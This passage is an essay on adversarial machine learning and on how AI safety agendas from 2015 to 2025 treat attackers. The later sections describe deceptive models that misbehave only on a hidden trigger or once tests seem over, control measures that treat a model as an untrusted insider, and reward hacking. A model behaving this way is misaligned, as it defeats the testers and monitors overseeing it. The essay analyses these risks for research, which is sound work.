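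Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven defences and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. Each figure is for the defence alone, although some designers had also proposed combining theirs with adversarial training. Mądry's method, which doesn't obscure the gradient, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Gilmer and colleagues added the results of two other papers by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner and counted 18 defences that were less robust than their designers had reported. Some published results should have raised suspicion. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a defence seems to hold up better against the white-box attacker, the white-box attack used in the test was probably weak.

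Such mistakes continued for years. About ten years after Szegedy's paper, Carlini gave alignment researchers an example in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. It was a defence published earlier that year at a top computer security conference. The network was 92% accurate on ordinary images. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack, accuracy rose to nearly 100% when it should have fallen. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

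### What an attacker needs to change

Even a defence that passed all these tests might not make any real system more secure. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes bounded changes to test images as the "standard" threat model for neural networks, but says it is unclear how this threat model applies to real deployments. Gilmer and colleagues had already examined that question. They found well over fifty papers that used essentially the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it by up to $\varepsilon$. They then looked for a product or service in which an attacker would have to make undetectable changes.

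| What the attacker has to do | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Make changes that nobody can detect | No compelling example |
| Preserve the content of a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Avoid arousing suspicion | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
| Deliver a particular kind of content | Sending spam or malware |
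| Meet no particular requirement | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

An undetectable change might help in some of these cases, but the attacker doesn't need one. Pirates showing a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers put up with the result.

Papers on defences often imagined an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from any angle and in any light. The wind also blows signs over, so designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway. Similarly, a driver who wants to evade a traffic camera can use a spray that makes the licence plate overexposed in photographs, so that a person checking the picture couldn't read it either.

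The limit on each pixel is also a poor guide to what people notice. Moving an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but can change many pixel values by far more than $\varepsilon$. Gilmer and colleagues also tried attacks on Mądry's MNIST network that ignored the limit and only had to keep the digit readable. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken the network within the limit, but altering the background pixels reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries, and required no information about the network.

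Training for robust accuracy can make some attacks easier. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered photographs, compared with 4.8% for the same design after ordinary training. An attacker who kept submitting random photographs until one was misclassified would need about eight attempts against the robust network and 21 against the ordinary one. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and they argue that a defence which increases errors on unaltered images should be presumed to make a system less secure.

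Ian Goodfellow, who helped write this critique and develop the fast gradient sign method, disagreed with that part of it. He argued that security depends less on how many errors exist than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. In his view, a designer should estimate how often attackers will be present and choose a network accordingly. In one comparison, a defended network was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers using the specified method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

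Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, made a similar calculation for companies. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every error costs the same, that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model handles attacks as well as other inputs. Then, leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is worth having only if

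$$pA>z$$

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

The last of these assumptions favors the robust model. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network lost 7.9 percentage points of ordinary accuracy and still failed on more than half of the attacked images. At those rates, the robust network would be the better choice only if attacks made up more than about 15% of inputs. If an error caused by an attacker did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, that threshold would fall to about 1.7%. Raff and colleagues accept that the difference in harm may be that large in fraud, for example, but they conclude that most companies would do better to change the system around the model.

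### What attackers and companies do

The rate of attacks is hard to estimate because evidence of real ones is scarce. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords and other information. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, attackers appeared to have used simple tricks, which *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) lists as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

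This evidence has gaps. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) notes that researchers inferred the attackers' methods from the pages and could confirm them only by asking the attackers. The sample also came from pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed any page that the detector confidently accepted as genuine, which is what a gradient-based attacker would want. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't yet prove the claim in their title.

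Apruzzese and colleagues had firmer evidence that a model is only one part of what an attacker faces. For example, Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block people who send large numbers of test messages. An attacker has to get past every layer and gets no immediate feedback. They also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave the cost of an attack or defence in money, and none counted people's time.

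Counting queries, as Lowd and Meek did, can be a misleading way to measure an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could follow much the same strategy without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best. This would usually take more attempts, so it matters how many attempts the system allows.

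Companies have mostly worried about other threats. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed people at 28 organisations and asked which attack on machine learning would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world, perhaps because none made things like cars or drones. One security analyst said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" and was more concerned about malware and fraudulent email.

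These answers show what worried the organisations, which may differ from the actual threats to them. Only five of the 28 reported a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that the well-known failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay explains some of the concern about poisoning. A later survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, found that the six most studied kinds of attack were all relevant to AI systems in use. But researchers often assumed that attackers had information they could rarely get.

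### Reasons to keep the bounded problem

Some researchers who study small changes to images meant them as a toy problem, not as a model of real attacks. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wanted a problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. The problem is easy to evaluate because a sufficiently small change leaves the correct answer the same, so researchers can test a network on many new images without having anyone label them.

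The results also help explain how networks learn, whether or not anyone attacks them. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a network with excellent test scores to a Potemkin village, a false front that looks convincing only from the expected direction. In an example from Carlini's talk, an invisible change to a picture of a cat makes a network label it guacamole, so the network can't be recognising cats the way people do. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still examines why this happens. Carlini (2021) told other researchers that what matters about a defence is whether they learn something new from it, even if it isn't robust.

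Resistance to small changes may also be a minimum requirement. Mądry and colleagues called robustness against well-defined classes of attackers "an important stepping stone" to full resistance. An attacker who can make any change that preserves an image's content can also make tiny ones, so a network that fails on tiny changes will fail against that attacker. The argument is sound if the attacker controls the input precisely, as when uploading an image file, but weaker if the attacker puts stickers on a street sign and can't control every pixel that a car's camera records.

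Meeting the minimum hasn't helped much with the rest of the problem. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best methods essentially trained networks on the metric itself, and that the resulting robustness didn't seem to extend to other kinds of change. They suggested presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. Yet *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers often still treat robustness and security as equivalent, especially when writing about adversarial attacks.

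### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench is the main public leaderboard. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, Mądry's limit of 8 levels out of 255, and AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks released in 2020. Designers might tune their defences to these attacks, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and aims to report the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated.

CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party listing from 2026, gives accuracy under attack as 66.1% for a network from 2021 and 71.1% for the best of two from 2023. It includes only three networks, so the record may well be higher. Even 71.1% is a large improvement on Mądry's 45.8%, which was measured against a weaker attack, but people have no trouble with these images. Carlini said in his talk that progress until 2020 had looked steady enough to suggest about 90% within a few years, but that it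 then levelled off.

Carlini estimated that researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years with very limited progress, and warned the alignment researchers in the audience that their own problem was harder. Image researchers could state their objective as a formula, but nobody has a formula for whether a chatbot has explained how to build a bomb. Carlini advised the alignment researchers to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples.

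Carlini also gave alignment researchers a reason to think about attackers even if they were worried only about what a model might do by itself. If an attacker can't make a model deceive its user, the model is unlikely to do so by chance. This holds only if the attacker has searched thoroughly, and the defences that failed had all survived their own designers' attacks.

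## Safety research agendas since 2015 and where they put attackers

Carlini was addressing alignment researchers, whose research agendas differed on whether attackers were part of their field. These agendas list problems worth working on and usually define them. If a problem appears under related work, readers can leave it to somebody else. The main agendas since 2015 have variously treated attackers as part of robustness, as separate from it, or as belonging under several headings at once.

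### Robustness as a guarantee

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the broadest definition. It first appeared in AI Magazine in 2015 and set out the research that an open letter with over 8,000 signatures had called for. It describes AI as robust if "the benefits are guaranteed", meaning that AI systems do what we want them to do. This definition includes most of what researchers now call alignment, because a system that flawlessly pursues the wrong goal isn't robust.

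Russell and colleagues divided robustness research into four areas. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means ensuring that a system that meets them has no unwanted effects. Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system. Control means ensuring that people can still correct the system once it is running.

A verification proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, the system's behaviour will satisfy requirements $\psi$. A system with such a proof can still do harm if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible may empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. No proof can rule out wrong requirements, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to compare $\psi$ with.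 An attacker can exploit either weakness, for instance by feeding false readings to a sensor that the proof assumes is accurate.

The article's discussion of security, one of the four areas, covers flaws in ordinary software, such as the Heartbleed bug, and the use of machine learning to detect intrusions and analyse malware. It doesn't mention inputs designed to make a model err, which researchers in adversarial machine learning had been studying in spam filters for a decade.

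Looking further ahead, Russell and colleagues also wrote that if researchers fail to solve validity and control, it may be useful to build "containers" for AI systems that could misbehave. Security researchers would then have to defend against attacks from outside a system and from "within" it, where the attacker is the AI itself.

Such a broad definition helps attract support but gives researchers no shared way to judge success. Someone could prove that an operating system never crashes and call this robustness research, without considering human values or an attacker who alters a model's inputs.

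### Accidents without attackers

The next year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covered a narrower subject, accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. It listed five problems that researchers could start experimenting on. Only one, "robustness to distributional shift", has robustness in its name. The robot that disables its own vision also comes from this paper, but there it illustrates reward hacking, a separate problem. The 2015 article would have counted the robot's behaviour as a failure of robustness.

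"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates distribution shift with a cleaning robot trained in factories that uses the same harsh chemicals in an office, or washes an office pet with soap the first time it encounters one. The paper sets two requirements for a model used on data that differs from its training data: it should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. Robust accuracy, the usual measure in image research, does not measure the second. A speech recogniser that mistranscribes a noisy recording but reports that it is unsure meets that requirement better than one that is confidently wrong.

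One method they discuss estimates a model's error on $p^*$ by giving each training example $x$ the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

so that inputs which have become more common count for more. Suppose 10% of a hospital's training scans came from a new type of scanner, which now produces half of all scans. Each training scan from the new machine gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the model errs on 20% of the new machine's scans and 2% of the others, its error rate on the training data is 3.8%, but the weighted estimate is 11%.

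The method assumes that the shift hasn't changed the correct answer for any given scan. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and untestable, and they warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when $p_0$ and $p^*$ are far apart. If the training data included no scans from the new scanner, there would be none to give extra weight to. An attacker looks for inputs that are missing from the training data and can switch to others once the engineers have worked out the weights, so the method suits hospital scans better than spam filtering.

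"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions attackers near the end, in a list of related problems that also includes privacy and fairness. The list has separate entries for security and abuse. A footnote explains that security involves attacks on a legitimate machine-learning system, as when a criminal tries to fool a face recognition system, while abuse involves attacks by a machine-learning system that an adversary controls, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" to break into a website.

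Security problems and abuse call for different remedies. Making AI harder to fool protects the owner of a face recognition system, but it only helps a criminal who uses AI to hack. The distinction is less clear for chatbots. Someone who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon is attacking a legitimate system, which is a security problem, in order to harm other people, which is abuse.

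Readers who followed this agenda could study how a robot might damage an office without considering anyone who wanted it to. Amodei and colleagues knew about attackers but left them out because their paper was about accidents. They cited Barreno and colleagues on the security of machine learning, thanked Ian Goodfellow for discussions, and expected research on accidents and research on security to overlap. Anyone who took the paper's definition of robustness without its statement of scope would have missed why it excluded attackers.

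### Whether the reward is right

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, brought attackers back into robustness. The team worked at DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google, and built small test environments called gridworlds, in which a program called an agent moves around a grid like a piece on a chessboard. Each gridworld has two scoring rules. The agent sees the reward function $R$ and learns to maximise it. The performance function $R^*$, which the agent doesn't see, scores what the designers actually want. Leike and colleagues used these functions to define two kinds of problem:

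$$R=R^*\ \Rightarrow\ \text{robustness problem}\qquad\qquad R\neq R^*\ \Rightarrow\ \text{specification problem}$$

In one specification problem, the agent steers a boat around a track and earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can earn just as much by moving back and forth over one tile. In one robustness problem, the agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, which is one cell higher or lower in the test than in training. The reward function and the designers' measure of performance both penalise falling into the lava, so an agent that falls in has the right objective but learned a route that no longer works.

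"AI Safety Gridworlds" treats adversaries as one of four robustness problems, along with distribution shift, safe exploration during learning, and actions that alter the agent's own program. The environment for adversaries has three rooms, each with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. In the green room, a friend guesses from the agent's past choices which box it will open next and puts the reward there. In the red room, a foe makes the same guess and puts the reward in the other box. In the white room, the reward's location is random.

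An agent that always opens the same box will do very well with the friend but soon get nothing from the foe. One that chooses at random will find the reward half the time in every room, whatever the foe does. This is the safest strategy against the foe, but it wastes half of the friend's help. Leike and colleagues wanted a single learning algorithm that could do well in all three rooms. Their foe is much weaker than the attackers in image research, since it can't see the agent's parameters and can only move a reward between two boxes.

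The rule sorts failures by whether the reward is right, regardless of who caused them. In another gridworld, the agent earns points for tomato plants that look watered, and it can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head. This is a specification problem. If a vandal put the bucket there instead, the agent's reward would still differ from its true performance, so it would still be a specification problem under the rule, although a security researcher would call it an attack.

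Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on the gridworlds. With some tuning, both became good at maximising the visible reward, but they struggled to reach the highest possible score on the robustness problems. They also scored badly on the hidden measure in the specification problems, as expected, because neither algorithm had a way to infer what the designers had left out. The team conceded that judging an agent by a hidden measure may seem unfair, but argued that real designers will leave things out too.

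The division is harder to apply outside a gridworld, where $R^*$ is only an idea of what the designers want. Suppose a household robot that has trained only in empty rooms breaks a vase. Its designers might say that they forgot to penalise breakages, or that the robot wasn't ready for a furnished room. Both explanations fit the training record. The same difficulty arises with what alignment researchers now call goal misgeneralisation.

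DeepMind kept the division and added a third category. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, announced a blog whose first article sorted technical safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Pedro Ortega, who co-wrote that article, had also worked on the gridworlds. A policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same categories. It describes specification as making a system's behaviour match its designers' intentions, and assurance as ensuring that human operators can easily analyse and understand the system. It describes a robust system as one that stays within safe limits "even in unfamiliar settings". This definition doesn't mention attackers, but another brief in the series is called *Robustness and Adversarial Examples*.

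Six months after the blog began, DeepMind published an article by Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) that describes robustness as "acceptably high performance even in the worst case". This standard is different because a system can perform well in most unfamiliar settings and still fail badly in one.

These categories made it easier to divide the work. Robustness researchers could take the objective as given, much as image researchers assume a photograph's label is correct. Specification researchers could leave both unfamiliar conditions and attackers to the robustness researchers.

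### Attackers under every heading

By 2021 attackers had a larger place in safety research agendas. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. Half of its robustness section is about rare events, such as the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading systems overreacted to one another and briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value. That half also lists stop signs that a self-driving car should ignore, including one printed on a shirt and one that a traffic officer is holding upside down.

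The other half is about adversaries. Like Gilmer and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues urged researchers to look beyond tiny changes to images, since malware can evade a detector without resembling any harmless program. They also suggested that work on the two halves might merge, because a system that can withstand the worst an adversary can do may also cope better with extreme events that happen by chance. They cited Anderson and Needham's paper on Satan's computer for this idea.

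Alignment has its own heading, but attackers appear under other headings besides robustness. Monitoring includes detecting people who misuse a model and finding hidden faults that someone planted by poisoning its training data. External safety includes cyberattacks on the software around a model. Under alignment, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that "optimizers and adversaries" can exploit an imperfect objective.

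They connect alignment to adversarial examples as follows. Designers can't write human values as a formula, so they may train one neural network to score outcomes and a second to find outcomes with high scores. Training then rewards the second network for finding any outcome that the first overrates. Suppose the scoring network greatly overrates one plan in 100,000. Someone who checks plans at random will rarely come across one. A search that compares a million plans will include about ten, and it will choose one of them if they score higher than the good plans. The scoring network therefore needs to withstand something very like an attack, even though nobody in this example wants to do harm.

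This argument weakens the case for treating robustness and alignment as separate subjects. Under separate headings, one researcher can study how to represent human values while another studies attacks, but the first researcher's model of those values may fail as soon as another system tries to maximise it. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted this and wrote that safety requires research on all four problems.

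### New views or new authors

The 2016 paper put attackers in a list of related problems, and the 2021 paper put them in its definition of robustness. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt helped write both. The later paper says that it extends the earlier one's themes, including robustness, with five years of hindsight, so the shift may not mean that they had changed their minds.

The backgrounds of the other two authors offer a simpler explanation. Nicholas Carlini had spent years breaking defences against adversarial examples. Dan Hendrycks had helped show that a defence which fails against attackers can still help with ordinary image disturbances. The two halves of the robustness section closely match these specialities. The subject had also changed, since Amodei and colleagues were writing about accidents. They never argued that resisting an attacker isn't a form of robustness, so Schulman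 and Steinhardt could have co-written both papers without changing their minds.

The 2015 article and the 2016 paper share no authors, although Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the article, took part in discussions about the paper. The 2016 and 2017 papers share no authors either. But three of the gridworld researchers, Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, had given detailed feedback on the 2016 paper, so they knew its narrower definition when they helped write a broader one. Up to 2021, then, most changes in the definition came with a change of authors. Lists of names can't show who argued for what, and some of these people may well have changed their minds too.

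### The user or the AI as the adversary

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's agenda. Its 30 authors include three of the gridworld researchers, Krakovna, Legg and Tom Everitt. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The agenda covers only harms serious enough to significantly damage humanity as a whole.

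"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) sorted problems mainly by whether the reward was right. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" (Shah et al., 2025) sorts risks largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Mistakes have no adversary, and structural risks arise from the interactions of many people, organisations or AI systems. The change may reflect a new view among the three people who worked on both papers, but they were a small part of the second paper's much larger team.

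| Source | What robustness covers | Where the attacker is |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Everything needed to guarantee AI's benefits | Inside robustness, under security |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Distribution shift, and knowing when performance is bad | Outside, among related problems |
| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | Problems in which the reward is right | Inside, beside distribution shift |
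| CSET, using DeepMind's 2018 categories | Safe operation in unfamiliar settings | Not in the definition |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Rare events and adversaries | Inside, and under the other three headings |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Resisting jailbreaks, and preventing rare failures of a model | The user under misuse, the AI under misalignment |

Abuse, a related problem in 2016, is close to what Shah and colleagues call misuse, now one of the two risks that their 2025 agenda concentrates on. Security in the 2016 sense has no obvious place among the agenda's four risks. A criminal who fools someone else's face recognition system fits best under misuse, but only if the criminal counts as a user. In the 2025 agenda, security mostly means preventing the theft of a model's parameters and taking precautions against the model itself. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu,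 Tang et al., 2025) uses a third definition of AI security, the use of AI to protect systems and data from cyberthreats. By that definition, a spam filter counts as AI security even if spammers can fool it.

The 2025 agenda discusses robustness under both misuse and misalignment. Under misuse, it means resisting jailbreaks, which are inputs that users give a model to make it produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Under misalignment, it means preventing rare failures in a model that usually behaves well, such as misbehaving once it sees convincing evidence that its tests are over. Shah and colleagues recommend adversarial training for both.

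Finding the inputs to train on may be much harder when the model itself is the adversary. A human attacker has to find an input on which the model fails, and testers can look for the same input first. A deceptive model could fail only on inputs that testers are unable to produce. In an example that Shah and colleagues take from Paul Christiano, the model might behave well until it sees the factors of a very large number. It could check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers' computers may be unable to find them. The agenda suggests altering the model's internal activations so that it behaves as if it had seen the factors, instead of searching for the input.

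Shah and colleagues don't expect training to catch everything, so they borrow a second line of defence from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider. They would restrict what it can access, log its actions, and have other systems monitor it. To test these measures, a team instructs or retrains a model to attempt harm and sees how far it gets. Ten years earlier, Russell and colleagues had foreseen such attacks from "within". Tests against human misuse follow Kerckhoffs's principle, since the testers may have full knowledge of the defences.

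Safety agendas have shifted much of their attention from accidents to attackers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gave an AI that overloads a power grid because it has misjudged demand as an example of the robustness problem. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" (Shah et al., 2025) describes an AI that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, but classes this as a mistake and leaves mistakes out of its agenda. Shah and colleagues argue that ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from mistakes very unlikely, and that defences strong enough to stop an adversary should also stop mistakes.

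The second argument works only for mistakes the defences were built to catch. A filter that blocks questions about weapons will not protect the power line. A system that checks every command sent to the grid might protect it from both hackers and mistakes, but only if it has information about which lines need maintenance. Shah and colleagues recommend adding such checks and introducing AI systems in stages, so they don't rely on this argument alone.

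Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk that people will use AGI to cause a catastrophe. They think alignment techniques without this drawback are possible in principle. To reduce the risk of misuse, they recommend robustness, AI control methods and especially good governance. Robustness in this sense protects other people from a user whose harmful intentions a well-aligned system might otherwise carry out.

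## Alignment without an outside attacker

By 2025, Google DeepMind's agenda treated a misaligned AI as an adversary in its own right. Alignment researchers had started borrowing the language of security about ten years earlier to describe failures that can happen without anyone intending harm. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviours for ones that score well. If the scoring has a flaw, the search can find it without an attacker. Researchers still disagree about whether that makes alignment a kind of security problem.

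### Christiano's equivalence claim

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", said he had stopped thinking of AI security as largely unrelated to AI control, his term for roughly what researchers now call alignment. He now thought the two sets of problems were "basically the same". He said he had absorbed much of this view from "Ian at OpenAI", presumably Ian Goodfellow, who worked there at the time.

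The case was partly tactical, since security problems sound less exotic than runaway machines. But Christiano also expected the technical problems to appear first as security problems. If an AI system would do something terrible in one rare situation, an attacker has a reason to create that situation, and may well do so before it arises by chance.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, hoped Christiano was wrong, because security demands that a system withstand inputs chosen to break it. Dai knew of two ways to achieve that. Engineers can prove a system secure, or they can find its weaknesses before the adversary does. The second way fails if the adversary is even slightly smarter than the engineers. Christiano replied that he would settle for a system that withstands adversaries no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. He thought adversarial training was the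 only viable approach, and he suggested measuring progress by how difficult it is to find a bad input. Lowd and Meek had measured spam filters in much the same way, by how much effort a spammer needed to find a message that got through.

Another reader pointed out that an AI can know things an outside attacker doesn't. Suppose it misbehaves only when it sees a certain password. Attackers are unlikely to guess it, so the flaw may never show up as a security problem. A third reader doubted that working out human values in detail resembles security at all. Christiano was sceptical that anyone needed to solve that problem early, as long as people kept effective control over what their AI systems did next.

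The password example is the more damaging objection because Christiano's equivalence works well for flaws that an outsider could trigger but leaves out flaws that only the AI can use. Christiano himself is the source of a similar example that Shah and colleagues used in 2025, in which a model waits for the factors of a very large number.

### Two meanings of security mindset

Alignment researchers also adopted the phrase "security mindset". Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, described it as thinking about how to make things fail, rather than how to make them work, as engineers do. One of his examples was a toy ant farm that came with a card to send off for live ants. A friend was surprised that anyone would post ants, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address a customer wrote down. In another example, a student collected her car from a dealership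 by giving only her last name, and realised that a thief could do the same.

Some of his readers protested that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader replied that engineers mostly have accidents in mind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky kept the phrase but moved the attacker out of the centre. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of very capable AI. His 2017 dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, is a conversation between a philanthropist and a security professional, who asks her to imagine a program that reads one kilobyte at a time. There are $2^{8000}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{2400}$. Suppose $10^{100}$ of them make the program misbehave. The chance of hitting one at random is

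$$\frac{10^{100}}{10^{2400}}=10^{-2300}$$

At a billion random inputs a second, the first failure would take around $10^{2291}$ seconds on average, while the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. An intelligent adversary who understands the program might still find one. When the philanthropist concludes that the adversary is the whole difficulty, the professional corrects her: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Any process that systematically selects for unusual states can reach failures that chance never would.

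Yudkowsky then divides security mindset into ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking them, and a deeper skill, which means guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. He could encrypt that key too, and hide seven keys in seven places, but an attacker who can read the disk directly may get them all. A programmer with the deeper skill stores only a hash of each password, a number that is easy to calculate from the password but very hard to reverse. The computer can still check what a user types, but a stolen file no longer reveals the passwords.

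A second example comes from *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Companies that didn't want replies to their emails used a return address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Someone registered it and began receiving bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. An engineer who disliked relying on unchecked assumptions could have avoided this without being clever enough to foresee it.

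Yudkowsky applies the lesson to an AI that rapidly improves itself while its programmers are asleep. When someone told him that such rapid improvement was unlikely, he answered that the design shouldn't depend on that guess. The system should measure its own progress and, after a set amount of improvement, suspend itself until a person approves what has happened so far.

All of Schneier's examples fall under what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia, the easier of the two skills he distinguishes. Yudkowsky admits that the division is his own, though he says security professionals already value both skills. Kerckhoffs's principle supports him, since a cipher designed to stay secure when the enemy knows how it works depends on one less assumption. But his argument fits the password example better than it fits AI. Hashing works because a programmer can say exactly what must stay secret and cryptographers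 have functions that keep it secret. Nobody has an equivalent function for an AI's goals, so an alignment researcher can accept all of Yudkowsky's advice and still not know what to build.

### Searches for loopholes

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, made the comparison with security more precisely in a talk at Google. In the published version, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, he argued that AI systems must be "robust to intelligent searches for loopholes". An attacker may chain together a dozen small vulnerabilities, none serious by itself. The similarity to AI lies in the search, which tends to end up at extremes that the programmers never pictured. Soares said he did not mean that AI systems might act adversarially. Alignment research is supposed to prevent that from happening, and he called it "a losing game" to try to outsmart arbitrarily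 intelligent adversaries.

His main example is Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*. Mickey wants a cauldron filled, so the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and it chooses the action with the highest expected score. Even with this modest-looking goal, a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full and has buckets to spare keeps pouring, because another bucket may raise the probability slightly. Mickey would also give −10 for a flooded workshop and a far worse score for a death, but he left those terms out of the broom's scoring.

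In Soares's real example, which involved a very simple program, the researchers Bird and Layzell used simulated evolution to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The winning design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up an oscillating signal from the test equipment, and did not use the chip's capacitor. This astonished the researchers, who were the only source of intelligence in the process.

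Economists know a version of this problem as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later.

A small calculation shows how this can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus a random error, and that both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One plan in 10,000 also has a fault that makes it score 100, but these plans are worth 0 on average. Someone picks the highest-scoring plan from a number of them.

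| Plans compared | Average true value of the plan picked |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0 |

A wider search finds better plans up to a point. Beyond that, it starts to find faulty plans, and eventually it finds only those. A designer who had tested the scoring on a thousand plans would have good reason to trust it.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant describe several ways a measure can fail. Picking the highest scores also picks the largest errors. A relationship that holds in ordinary cases may not hold in extreme ones, and changing the measure may not change the thing it was supposed to track. Somebody may also game the measure on purpose, which is the only one of these failures that needs an adversary.

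### Robustness to scale

The agendas had mostly covered robustness to new data or to an attacker. In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) asked whether a system would cope with a change in its own abilities.

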